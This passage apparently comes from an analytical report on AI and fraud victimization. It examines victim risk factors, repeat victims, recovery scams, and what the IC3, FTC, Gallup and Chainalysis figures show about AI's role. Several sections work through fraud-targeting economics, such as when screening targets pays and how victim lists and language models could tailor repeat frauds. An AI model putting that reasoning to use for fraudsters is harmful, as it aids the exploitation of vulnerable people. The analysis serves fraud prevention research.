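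Older people's larger losses are also weak evidence of poor judgment. In American complaints from 2024, the median loss was $1,450 for people aged 80 and over and $450 to $500 for those aged 20 to 59, according to Hanoch and colleagues. But older people have often had decades to save. If a retiree with $300,000 and a young worker with $30,000 each lose a tenth of their savings, the retiree loses ten times as much without being any easier to persuade. Younger people were more likely to report losing money (44% against 24%). At Nationwide, people under 30 accounted for 6% of romance fraud cases but 14% of the losses, so older victims do not always lose more.

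### How much a risk factor improves the odds

Even a real risk factor may be a poor way to pick out individuals. Suppose that a fraudster could contact 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) would pay, and that some sign, such as a personality trait, is present in 60% of those who would pay and 30% of everyone else. If the fraudster contacted only people with the sign, they would reach 60 who would pay and 2,970 who wouldn't. This would double the share who pay, but only from 1% to about 2%, and the fraudster would miss the other 40 people who would have paid.

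The assumed 1% is for a single fraud attempt, and the lifetime risk is higher. Kieffer and Mottola cite estimates that about 7% of older investors and 10% of Americans aged 40 and over have been victims of investment fraud.

AARP published percentages from the survey of 214 victims, so we can do the same calculation with real signs. The fourth column of the table assumes that 1% of investors would pay and that the victims in the survey resemble that 1%.

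| Sign | Victims | Other investors | Paying share among people with the sign | Payers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See acquiring money as one of life's most important achievements | 60% | 41% | 1.5% | 40% |
| Think the best returns often come from unregulated investments | 48% | 30% | 1.6% | 52% |
| Get at least one investment sales call a month | 58% | 32% | 1.8% | 42% |
| Make five or more investment decisions a year | 42% | 11% | 3.7% | 58% |

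Frequent investing is by far the strongest sign, but it also most obviously reflects exposure. The number of sales calls people receive may partly be a result of the fraud, because fraudsters sell one another the details of people who have paid. Doug Shadel, who co-wrote the study, told AARP that even people with all of the risk factors won't "necessarily lose money to investment fraud".

Combining signs can improve the prediction considerably. If three signs like the one in the first example were independent of each other, the odds that someone with all three would pay would be eight times the starting odds. About 7.5% of this group would pay, but the group would include only 22% of all the people who would pay. Real signs overlap, so the gain would be smaller. For example, someone who trades often probably also gets more sales calls.

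Several survey studies each combined many traits in one statistical model. Their measures of fit are hard to compare, so the table converts them to the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen victim a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-victim. Guessing would give 50%. The conversion is rough and assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The last column shows what share of the highest-scoring tenth of people would pay if 1% of all people would.

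| Survey | Type of fraud | Victims | Victim scores higher | Paying share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadoya and colleagues | Fake bills, loan guarantees and refunds | 558 | 63% | 2% |
| Whitty, 2019 | Any online fraud | 1,057 | 70% | 3% |
| Whitty, 2016 | Romance fraud | 200 | 91% | 7% |

The 2019 results come from Whitty's *Predicting susceptibility to cyber-fraud victimhood*, which used the same British panel as her romance study. All participants said they had come across an online scam, which removes one difference in exposure. The 70% figure is for predictions from personality, age and education. Adding online habits, such as shopping and posting pictures, improved the prediction only slightly.

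The result for romance fraud is much better, about as good as the 90% accuracy that Herley assumed for a fraudster's scoring system. Romance fraud victims may be more distinctive than victims of online fraud in general. But Whitty tested the prediction on the same people she used to build it, after the victims had lost their money. She also suggests that middle-aged and educated people may be more likely to use dating sites, where romance fraudsters look for targets. If so, the model partly predicts who uses a dating site, which wouldn't help a fraudster choose among the people already on one.

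In *Who can spot an online romance scam?*, more impulsive people were better at telling fraudulent dating profiles from genuine ones. They might still be more likely to pay once a supposed partner claims to have an emergency, but their risk doesn't seem to come from failing to recognize fake profiles.

### What a model could find out

The easiest facts to find about someone are often not the most useful for predicting whether they will pay. Hanoch and colleagues note that fraudsters can readily learn a person's age, sex, job and marital status from social media. They also mention a hacker who sold a database on 700 million LinkedIn users for $5,000. Fraudsters find it much harder to tell whether someone is impulsive, takes risks or reasons carefully.

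A language model might narrow that gap by inferring traits from what people write, much as advertisers were already guessing how extraverted people were from the pages they liked on Facebook. But a model working from a few posts would normally have less accurate information about those traits than the surveys, whose participants answered long personality questionnaires. Even if it matched the questionnaires perfectly, it would identify victims no better than the surveys did with those traits.

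Inaccurate guesses quickly reduce the benefit. In the example of a sign that 60% of payers and 30% of other people have, a model that judges correctly 80% of the time whether someone has the sign would flag 56% of the payers and 38% of the others. Payers would make up about 1.5% of the people it flagged, instead of 2% with perfect guesses, so one mistake in five removes about half of the gain.

In two field trials published in 2026, even basic facts were missing or wrong. The Braunschweig researchers found no public information about almost half of the staff, and the system in the Milan thesis often got people's names wrong. Stronger models would probably do better with the same sources, but they couldn't find a bereavement that nobody had posted about. Neither trial tested whether a model could infer loneliness, wealth or grief, and its accuracy on names is weak evidence of how well it would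 infer them.

Fraud operators already ask targets about their jobs and savings and drop the unpromising ones, and a model could do the same in many more chats. A target's replies to the first messages may predict payment better than any personality score, because they show how that person reacts to this particular fraud. No published study seems to have tested how well a model can predict from early messages who will pay.

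Cheaper conversations also make prediction less valuable. In the earlier example based on Herley's model, 1% of 100,000 people would pay, and each victim would bring in $2,000. Suppose the fraudsters pursue only frequent investors, and the percentages from the AARP survey apply.

| Cost of a failed conversation | Profit from pursuing everyone | Profit from pursuing only frequent investors |
|---|---|---|
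| $50 | −$2.95 million | $0.30 million |
| $0.50 | $1.95 million | $0.83 million |

Selecting only frequent investors turns a loss into a profit when conversations are expensive, but more than halves the profit when they are cheap, because the fraudsters give up the 58% of payers who don't invest frequently. Excluding everyone who doesn't invest frequently would make sense only if a failed conversation cost more than about $13. Prediction remains useful where human time is scarce, as in the extraction stage, and for finding rich people, from whom fraudsters can take more. But an organization that can automate most of the conversation has less reason to decide in advance whom to talk to.

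### Finding susceptible people and making people susceptible

Better targeting changes who receives fraud attempts, as operators' screening by hand does, but it doesn't make any individual more likely to pay. Tailoring the message might, especially if the person is lonely, impulsive or grieving, but no published experiment seems to have shown that tailoring works better on such people. The phishing trial with older volunteers had no comparison group, and surveys of victims don't vary the message, so neither can be used to test this.

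A suitable experiment would first measure a trait such as loneliness, then randomly assign lonely and less lonely people to receive tailored or untailored messages. Suppose tailoring raised compliance from 2% to 4% among lonely people and from 1% to 2% among the rest. Its proportional effect would be the same in both groups, but it would add 200 victims per 10,000 lonely people and only 100 per 10,000 others. A fraudster would therefore gain more from tailoring messages to lonely people.

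Tailoring might also work best on people who don't fit the old profiles, such as the cautious targets whom operators now abandon. Those profiles come from surveys in 2010 and 2016, so they describe the people whom fraudsters could deceive before language models were widely available. In a 2026 commentary quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, researchers urge their field to move beyond "static profiles of 'at-risk' individuals" and study how people, circumstances and technology interact. If AI persuades people who used to be hard to defraud, a model trained on past victims would flag the wrong people.

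## Why past victims lose money again

A record of earlier payments is a much better guide to who will pay a fraudster than personality or age, which predict it only weakly. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, monitored 2,253 American addresses from which someone had recently mailed money to a scam. Within about four months, people at 7% of the addresses with one known payment had paid a mail scam again, compared with 29% of the addresses with several. Among people who had already paid a mail scam, those in their 70s and 80s were only 9% more likely to pay again than those in their 50s, according to *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024).

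### How often people pay again

Surveys are a poor way to count repeat victims. In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 934 people at addresses from which postal inspectors had intercepted a payment to a scam, and 34.6% reported no fraud in the past 12 months. Some of the payments were more than 12 months old, and another member of the household may have answered, but some victims had probably forgotten the payment or never realized it was a fraud.

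Fraudsters keep records of the people who pay them. Postal inspectors seized the customer databases of four mail fraud organizations, two that sold psychic readings and two that ran fake sweepstakes and lotteries. Langton and colleagues linked the names and addresses and counted almost 11.9 million payments by 1.38 million Americans between 1999 and 2018. About 62% of these people had paid more than once. The 9% who paid more than 20 times made an average of 59 payments each and supplied 62% of the revenue. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021), an earlier analysis of the seized data, found that the 10,000 most frequent payers had each responded between 82 and 562 times.

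The 62% figure combines people who kept paying the same fraudster, as a romance-baiting victim does with each new deposit, and people who fell for a different one. The two groups can be roughly separated using the results that Langton and colleagues published.

| Payments in the four databases | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| One payment | 38% |
| Several payments, all to the same organization | 43% |
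| Payments to two or more organizations | 19% |

The last figure is a minimum, because the victims could also have paid any number of organizations whose records nobody seized.

Better evidence that people fall for new frauds comes from 2,857 addresses that Langton and colleagues collected for their trial. People at these addresses had mailed money to scams between July 2021 and January 2023. Of the addresses, 70% were already in the four seized databases, although all four organizations had stopped operating by 2018. Only about 1% of American households would be in those databases. The 70% figure may not be typical, because a later batch of addresses differed so much in its overlap with the old records that the researchers left it out. It also doesn't show how many of the earlier victims paid again, because it covers only people who paid recently.

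These rates probably don't carry over to investment and romance fraud. The average mail fraud payment was around $25 to $35 and rose little when victims paid again, so someone could pay dozens of times. A person who has just lost their retirement savings may have nothing left to send. No one seems to have published a comparable analysis of payment records from romance baiting.

### Lasting differences or the effect of the first loss

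Some past victims may have been more likely than other people to pay fraudsters even before their first loss. Or the first loss may make them more susceptible, because it can leave them in debt, ashamed, isolated and desperate to get the money back. Fraudsters can also sell victims' details, which exposes those victims to more fraud attempts.

Lasting differences in people's susceptibility to fraud can produce a high rate of repeat victimization, even if paying once does not make anyone more susceptible. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 people have a 50% chance of paying any fraudster who contacts them, and the other 900 have a 2% chance. If fraudsters contact everyone once, about 68 people (7%) pay. If they contact those 68 again, about 25 (37%) pay again.

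The same effect makes another finding hard to interpret. Langton and colleagues found that an average of 201 days passed between a victim's first and second payments, but only 20 days between payments after the twentieth. Victims may have paid more often as they were drawn in, or the average may have fallen because only people who pay often reach a twenty-first payment. If one person pays every 200 days and another every 20 days, the average gap is 110 days at first and falls to 20 once the slower payer drops out of the data, though neither has sped up.

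Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing people whose first payment to a fraudster went through with similar people whose bank blocked it. If the loss itself raises the risk of another, the first group should be more likely to pay another fraudster later.

The mail fraud trial accidentally provided something close to half of this comparison. Inspectors had returned the intercepted payments, so people with only one known payment had got their money back, and the fraudster had never received their reply. In the group that received no warning, people at 8 of the 90 addresses with one known payment (8.9%) sent money to another scam within about four months. The Postal Inspection Service estimates that 3% of American adults have ever mailed money to a mass-marketing fraud. If the returned payment really was the first, a first loss cannot explain that difference. But the result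 rests on only eight addresses, and about half of the people with one known payment who answered a survey had experienced other kinds of fraud. People with one known payment may also have been receiving more scam letters than most people.

Another approach is to measure people's vulnerability before they are defrauded. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a six-question scale of financial vulnerability that 304 Americans had answered in 2018. By 2022, 12.5% of those with the highest scores reported having been defrauded, compared with 1.9% of those with the lowest. This supports the idea that some people are lastingly more vulnerable than others, although only 19 people reported a fraud. The researchers excluded anyone who reported a fraud from before 2018, but the 2022 question covered only the previous five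 years, so someone defrauded in 2010 could have stayed in the study and scored as vulnerable because of that loss.

The evidence on whether losing money to fraud changes people is mixed. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization*, which used earlier waves of the same long-running survey, found that older victims had less wealth but no measurable harm to their cognitive, psychological or physical health. Many of those frauds may have been small. The 58 victims in the Associated Press investigation, some of whom had lost everything, all said they felt alone and confused afterwards. One of them, a retired nurse named Susan Bivins, sent more than $200,000 from her retirement accounts to a man posing as a federal agent. She then owed $80,000 in tax on the withdrawals and had to sell her home (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026, *Scams in the US are at a record high*).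 Someone in that position has an obvious reason to listen to a promise of quick money. In the survey by DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, people who were lonely or had no emergency savings reported more frequent fraud, but a single survey cannot show whether the fraud came before or after these problems.

For mail fraud, the data weakly favor lasting differences between people over changes in the victim after the first loss. They provide little evidence about the role of selling victims' details. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) points out that the seized databases list payments but not the letters that people ignored. The most frequent payers might therefore just be the people who received the most letters.

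Whatever makes past victims vulnerable, warnings can reduce their risk of losing money again. In the trial reported in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025), 28.6% of households that received no warning paid again, compared with 23.5% of those that received a series of warnings and fraud-prevention materials. The paper describes this as a 22% reduction in risk, but the published counts give 18%. Among households that received a single warning letter, the rate was 26.2%, and its difference from the no-warning rate could easily be due to chance.

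### Victim lists and recovery fraud

Mail fraudsters trade, rent and sell what they call "suckers lists", according to Langton and colleagues. The seized databases held names, addresses, the date and amount of every payment, and often a date of birth, which the psychics had asked for to make their readings seem more accurate. A suckers list could contain the same details, and a buyer could use the dates and amounts to pick out the people who paid most often.

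Victims can also attract fraudsters by asking for help. In *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024), Acharya, Saad and colleagues posted 25,000 fake messages on Twitter that appeared to come from people having trouble with their cryptocurrency wallets. More than 9,000 scammers responded. They moved the conversation to email, Instagram or Telegram, then asked for a payment or the secret phrase that controls the wallet, which would let them empty it. Fraudsters may also advertise where victims go to complain. *Clean Up the Mess* (2024), a study of unreliable entries on cryptocurrency-abuse reporting sites, has a category for complaints about fake recovery services and excludes entries that promote such services.

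Recovery fraud means charging a past victim a fee for a false promise to get the lost money back. The first loss clearly matters here, because only someone who has lost money would pay to recover it. The fraudster finds a victim through a list or a public plea for help, then poses as someone who can trace or seize the money. IC3 has warned about fictitious law firms and about people impersonating its own staff. The fraudster asks for a fee in advance and, after the victim pays, can invent another charge, much as the fake trading platforms do.

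The Associated Press described one such approach in a story published by Fortune. Simon, whose wife of 43 years had died, went online for companionship and met "Emily". Over the next few months, the people behind Emily took $800,000 from him. He had borrowed $185,000, which he then had to repay, and he owed tens of thousands of dollars in extra taxes. He said he reported the crime to the local police and the FBI, but nothing came of it. Then another scammer contacted him and offered, for a fee, to connect him with the Secret Service, supposedly to recover his losses. The AP does not report that he paid.

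Simon's experience shows why the offer can seem plausible. He wanted an investigator to call, and the caller claimed to be able to reach one. The impersonation also makes real help harder to recognize. Like a recovery fraudster, an FBI agent who phones a victim under Operation Level Up is a stranger who already knows about the fraud, but the agent won't ask for a fee.

### What the FBI's $1.4 billion includes

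IC3 received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. A footnote in IC3's report warns that the losses may include money lost in the earlier scam that led the victim to the recovery company. ASIS's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*, an article from an association of security professionals, repeats both figures but omits the footnote.

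Most of the losses reported in recovery-scam complaints probably come from the earlier scams. These complaints average about $133,000 each, slightly more than the $117,000 average for cryptocurrency investment fraud. Victims who had already lost that much are unlikely to have paid as much again in recovery fees.

*ScamChatBot* (2024), a study of scammers who offer to restore lost social media accounts, allows a very rough estimate of the fees. Other people had reported four of the scammers' cryptocurrency addresses for recovery fraud, and the median amount coming in was $6,720. If all 10,516 complainants had paid that much, the fees would total about $71 million, or 5% of IC3's $1.4 billion. Four addresses are far too few for a reliable estimate, and some complainants may have paid nothing. Even so, IC3's figure is not a usable measure of what recovery fraudsters took, and it can't be added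 to IC3's investment losses because the same money may be in both.

### What AI could add

A record of the first fraud can show what someone has lost, what they still own, whom they trust and which excuses they believed, which makes it unusually useful for tailoring a second one. Reporters found Emily's fake profile and hundreds of pages of Simon's conversations with her among documents leaked from the compound in Myanmar where his money went. It is not known whether the false recovery agent had seen those conversations.

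As in phishing, accurate details could make the fraudster more believable. A person who knows the date and amount of a victim's last deposit seems to have access to an official file. But a fraudster could achieve much of this effect with a form letter that has blanks for the name, amount and platform. A model could also search hundreds of pages and answer the victim's questions about the case. The details could also make the victim suspicious, since someone who has just been defrauded may wonder how a stranger knows them.

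Cheaper conversations would make it profitable to target many past victims whom fraudsters now drop because they have only a few hundred dollars left. Suppose that 10% of past victims would pay a recovery fee, so that a fraudster has, on average, nine failed conversations for each payment. If each failure costs $50, the fraudster loses money unless the fee is more than $450. If AI cuts that cost to $0.50, any fee above $4.50 is profitable.

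Mail fraud organizations could survive on payments of about $25, most of them from people who paid repeatedly, because letters were cheap to send. If AI models make long conversations almost as cheap, investment and romance fraudsters could also start taking small amounts from the same people again and again.

If AI lets scammers target past victims more often, repeat victimization would increase even if AI made no one more susceptible. If a past victim has a 5% chance of paying at each independent attempt, going from one attempt a year to ten raises the yearly chance of another loss from 5% to about 40%.

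It is unclear how widely recovery fraudsters use language models. IC3 doesn't separately report recovery complaints that mention AI, and the FBI's remarks about AI that ASIS quotes are about investment scams. The chatbot in *ScamChatBot* was the researchers' own tool for drawing out scammers. The idea that AI makes past victims easier to defraud again is so far inferred from what fraudsters' records contain and from how tailoring works in phishing.

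## What the loss figures show about AI

Reported US losses to investment and romance fraud rose by about a third in 2025, to $9.6 billion. AI may have contributed, but the total can also rise because more people pay, each pays more, or more victims report their losses. Dividing the losses by the number of complaints at least shows whether the average loss per victim went up.

### More complaints or larger losses

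The table uses the FBI's figures, from the 2025 annual report of its complaint center, IC3.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment complaints | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 | +52% |
| Investment losses | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +32% |
| Loss per investment complaint | $115,500 | $137,100 | $118,500 | −14% |
| Romance complaints | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 | +29% |
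| Romance losses | $653 million | $672 million | $929 million | +38% |
| Loss per romance complaint | $36,600 | $37,500 | $40,100 | +7% |

Investment losses grew in 2025 only because the number of complaints rose, as the average loss fell. The rise in complaints also accounts for about four-fifths of the growth in romance losses. This pattern is more consistent with AI helping fraudsters reach more people than with AI increasing the loss per victim. If cheaper conversations let fraudsters target people who have less money, the number of victims would rise and the average loss would fall.

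The change in average investment loss depends on the years compared, though. The average loss rose by 19% in 2024 but fell back in 2025. Over the two years, it rose by 3% while complaints rose by 84%.

The small rise in the average romance loss may not mean much either, because romance-baiting cases can count as investment or romance fraud. If analysts had filed about 750 more of these cases under romance than they would have the year before, and the average loss in those cases had matched the average for investment fraud, that would explain the whole increase. Those 750 cases would equal only 1% of investment complaints.

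IC3 does not know how many people the fraudsters contacted, so the 52% rise in investment complaints could reflect 52% more attempts or a 52% higher success rate.

People may also have become more likely to complain. Between 2024 and 2025, complaints to IC3 about identity theft rose by 48%, and those about harassment and stalking rose by 85%. More persuasive chatbots are unlikely to have caused the rise in stalking complaints. But complaints about undelivered goods and unpaid sellers rose by only 14%, so a general increase in reporting probably doesn't fully explain the larger increases.

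A change in who reports can also change the average loss. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, found that victims had reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement only 3% of scams costing less than $125, compared with 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. In a hypothetical example, 900 people lose $20,000 each and 100 lose $500,000 each, and 10% of the first group and 30% of the second report it. The 120 complaints average $140,000. If the first group's reporting rate rises to 15% the next year and nothing else changes, there are 165 complaints averaging about $107,000. Complaints rise by 38% and the average falls by 23%. Total reported losses rise by only 5%, so a change of this kind could explain the falling average in the FBI's data but not most of the growth in losses.

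### Older victims lost more each

The average investment loss did not fall in every group. Subtracting complaints by people aged 60 and over from the totals gives the average for all other complainants, including those who did not state their age.

| Average loss per complaint | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, aged 60 and over | $194,100 | $207,900 | +7% |
| Investment, everyone else | $123,100 | $91,500 | −26% |
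| Romance, aged 60 and over | $51,100 | $57,300 | +12% |
| Romance, everyone else | $27,500 | $26,600 | −3% |

These figures are consistent with AI making some people easier to defraud. Investment complaints from people aged 60 and over rose by 79% in a year, and the average loss per complaint also rose. But fraudsters might just have targeted older people more because they have more savings. Rising share and house prices could also have given older victims more to lose.

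The age figures may also be unreliable. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by more than a third. A rise that large probably reflects a change in how many people gave their age or in how IC3 recorded it. The same change might have moved some older investment victims out of the "everyone else" group.

Surveys give a rough estimate of how many scam attempts reach older people. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), about 70% of people aged 60 and over said a suspected scammer contacted them at least once a day, compared with about 40% of those under 30. Yet Gallup found that people of different ages were about equally likely to have lost money to a scam in 2025. Together, these results suggest that an average attempt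 works less often on an older person. But people can count only the attempts they recognize, and those who suspect every unfamiliar caller will report more attempts.

### The Federal Trade Commission's figures

The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a broader database of fraud reports. IC3 contributes complaints to it, so it is not an independent check on the FBI's figures. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), people filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Investment fraud accounted for $7.9 billion of those losses, up from the $5.7 billion the FTC reported for 2024.

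Fraud losses in this database have risen by nearly 430% since 2020, and the FTC attributes this largely to a sharp increase in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. This suggests that the growth came more from larger losses per victim than from more victims. But much of the growth came too early for AI chatbots to explain it. Losses roughly tripled from about $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Losses then rose by about 80% over the next three years, and AI might have helped sustain that growth.

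According to the FTC, the share of people reporting a fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38% in 2024, while the number of fraud reports was stable. This share would rise if fraudsters had become more successful with the people they contacted, but also if people stopped reporting scams they had ignored. Most people who delete a suspicious text never tell the FTC, so the share of reporters who lost money is weak evidence of susceptibility, which depends on how many of the people contacted lose money.

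The 2024 figures also suggest that the average loss fell. The number of reports was stable, but the share that included a loss rose from 27% to 38%, so about 41% more people reported losing money. Total losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss per person who lost money fell by about 11%. IC3's average investment loss rose that year, however, so the trend can depend on the database and the type of fraud.

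Reports of romance fraud and losses from it grew at about the same rate. The FTC received 55,604 romance fraud reports in the first nine months of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*. Losses for the whole year also rose by 22%, according to the FTC (2026). The agency's notice gives the total as "$1.48 million", evidently a misprint for billion, since losses had already passed $1.16 billion by September. The periods differ slightly, but the average loss per report seems to have barely changed.

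Averages can also hide what happens to a typical victim. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026), which uses the same nine months of FTC data, reports a median loss of about $2,050 among the 33,914 people who lost money. The mean was about $34,300, almost 17 times as much. The half of victims who lost the least accounted for at most 3% of the total, so if AI had doubled their losses, the total would have risen by no more than that. Total losses could therefore barely change even if AI had a large effect on typical victims, while a few very large losses could look like a trend.

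### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025, IC3 began counting complaints that mention AI. It tagged 22,364, with losses of $893 million. No earlier count exists, so the figures cannot show whether these complaints are increasing, but their average loss can be compared with that of other complaints.

| | AI-tagged complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | Average loss, AI-tagged | Average loss, others |
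|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Romance | 626 | 2.7% | $30,400 | $40,400 |

AI-tagged investment complaints involved 24% more money than other investment complaints, while AI-tagged romance complaints involved 25% less than other romance complaints. If AI conversation made people pay more, we would most expect to see a rise in romance fraud. But neither difference is good evidence, because the tag does not identify the frauds that used AI.

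Some investment frauds involve AI only as an advertising claim. The FTC has taken action against companies that exaggerated how much money customers could make with their AI products. Someone who loses savings to a fake "AI trading" platform would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if a person had written every message. Other victims mention AI because they saw a celebrity deepfake, which might have been the same for every viewer.

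A few very large losses could also explain the higher average for AI-tagged investment fraud. A dozen losses of about $10 million each would account for the entire gap. IC3 publishes totals but no medians, so it is unclear whether a typical victim in this group lost more than other victims.

The romance category includes calls in which a fraudster imitates a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice. In its discussion of AI, IC3 reports losses of more than $5 million from these distress scams. If that money is part of the $19 million in AI-tagged romance losses, over a quarter of those losses involved no feigned romance. A single frightening call may also bring in less money than months of courtship, which would lower the category's average loss.

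Many victims probably don't know that AI was involved. Suppose fraudsters use AI in half of all investment frauds and this raises the average loss in those cases from $100,000 to $130,000, but only one in ten of those victims notices the AI. Complaints that mention AI would then average $130,000. The other complaints would average about $114,000, because almost half of them also involved AI. The true difference of $30,000 would appear as about $16,000.

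The loss figures could also overstate AI's effect. People who have lost their life savings may spend longer working out what happened and write more detailed complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI. AI-tagged complaints would then involve larger losses even if AI had no effect on what people paid.

Investment losses tagged as involving AI came to $632 million, out of more than $8 billion in all investment losses. IC3 argues that this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realize how far AI is involved. That may well be true, given how routinely scam compounds use ChatGPT, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the same gap would appear if most of the frauds had used no AI.

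The published counts of AI-tagged complaints by type are also incomplete. They add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses, which leaves out 40% of all AI-tagged complaints and 11% of the losses. IC3 does not explain the gap. If many of the missing complaints concern investment fraud, the average of $145,100 could change considerably.

Some estimates nevertheless treat the tag as a measure of AI fraud. The Consumer Federation of America put losses to "AI-enabled fraud" in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That figure and the federation's estimate for all online crime are each about seven times the corresponding FBI total, so the federation seems to have multiplied both FBI totals by the same number to allow for unreported crime. This cannot correct for victims who reported a fraud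 without knowing that it involved AI, or for those who mentioned AI only because the fraudster advertised it.

### Asking victims directly

Gallup asked people whose household had lost money to a scam in 2025 whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and 12% said yes. Only about 2% of all complaints to IC3 are tagged as involving AI. Some of the difference is probably because Gallup asked all of these people about AI, while IC3 counts only people who mention it themselves. The two sources also cover different frauds. Many of Gallup's cases involved fake shopping websites, and the median loss in its survey was $500.

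The 12% comes from 472 people, with a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 7% to 17%. More importantly, respondents had to judge for themselves whether the scammer had used AI, which Gallup acknowledges is hard to detect. Most people who texted an AI agent in the seven-day experiment thought it was human, and they would have answered no.

Even an exact count of scams that use AI would not show whether AI made anyone more likely to pay. Scammers could use AI in 90% of scams because it is cheap, without making any of them more persuasive. If Gallup repeated its survey with the same questions, it could detect changes in losses over time, but only large ones. Its estimate of total losses, $68 billion, has a 95% confidence interval from $33 billion to $114 billion, so losses could double between two such surveys without the change clearly exceeding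 sampling error.

### Fraud groups that buy AI tools

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has compared fraud operations instead of complaints. It looked for operations that had sent cryptocurrency to Chinese-language vendors of AI tools, including face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Many of these vendors sell through Telegram. Jacqueline Burns Koven, the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, presented the results to a US Senate committee (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026).

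| | Linked to AI vendors | Not linked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven takes the number of transfers as a sign that AI helps scammers handle more victims at once, and the higher revenue as a sign that it makes the larger scams more persuasive. The second conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for operations linked to AI vendors and $133 for the others. This comparison is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that nearly all the extra revenue came from more transfers.

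More transfers do not necessarily mean more victims, since one person can pay many times. If AI persuaded each victim to pay nine times instead of once, it would have hugely increased their susceptibility. Chainalysis would need to group the transfers by victim to rule out this possibility.

Larger groups may also simply buy more tools. An organization with hundreds of staff has more reason to buy face-swapping software than one person with a phone, and it would take in more money with or without the software. Chainalysis's other comparisons strongly suggest this kind of bias. Burns Koven describes scams that use phishing kits as 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk as 238 times more effective. Buying accounts does not make a fraudster more persuasive, and it is hard to believe that doing so multiplies an ordinary group's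 income by 238. Since the same method produces that ratio, its ratio of 4.5 for AI tools is weak evidence that AI raised anyone's revenue.

The comparison group probably includes many AI users too. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, where Chainalysis cannot see the purchases. A group that used a ChatGPT subscription would count as unlinked. Chainalysis also sells data and software for tracing and preventing crypto fraud, so it benefits when governments and banks see AI-driven scams as a growing threat. Its payment data may still be sound, but this commercial interest is a reason to examine its interpretation carefully.

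Another Chainalysis finding fits less well with the view that AI mainly helps scammers reach more people. The average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, which the company sees as a sign of "more sophisticated targeting and victim profiling", according to Investment Executive. Total payments to crypto scams rose much less, from $12 billion to at least $14 billion, according to Asia Times. If the averages cover the same payments as these totals, the number of payments must have fallen by about two-thirds, from roughly 15 million to 5 million.

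Such a fall would be surprising in a year when complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48%. Perhaps victims made fewer but larger transfers. Someone who loses $100,000 makes about 128 transfers at the 2024 average but 36 at the 2025 average. Or schemes that collect many small payments may have shrunk while others grew. Chainalysis also keeps adding newly identified scam addresses to its data for past years, and it may find the largest ones first, which would make the latest average too high. In the IC3 data, the average loss to cryptocurrency investment fraud fell by about 16% in 2025.

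The payment data also suggest that romance baiting still depends at least partly on human labor. Since about 2022, payments to these scams have dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, according to Burns Koven, who uses the pattern to show that the scammers are in East and Southeast Asia. A fully automated scam would not need to pause for the holiday. The people who stopped work may have been the senior staff who extract victims' money, or the money launderers, rather than the operators who chat with victims. If groups automate more of their work, the holiday drop should shrink.

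### What data would identify an effect

To identify an effect of AI, researchers would need records of a fraud group's attempts, replies and payments from before and after it adopted a model. They would also need records for the same periods from a similar group that did not adopt one.

| | People contacted | Replies | Payers | Average loss | Loss per person contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 500,000 | 10,000 | 100 | $50,000 | $10 |
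| Group A, after | 2,000,000 | 40,000 | 480 | $50,000 | $12 |
| Group B, before | 500,000 | 10,000 | 100 | $50,000 | $10 |
| Group B, after | 500,000 | 10,000 | 110 | $50,000 | $11 |

Group A's total takings rise from $5 million to $24 million, and complaint data would show almost five times as many victims. Most of the increase comes from contacting four times as many people. The loss per person contacted rises by 20%, but it also rises by 10% in group B, perhaps because cryptocurrency became more popular. The model might therefore explain an increase of about 9% (1.2/1.1). The share of people who reply stays at 2%, so any effect must have come later in the conversation.

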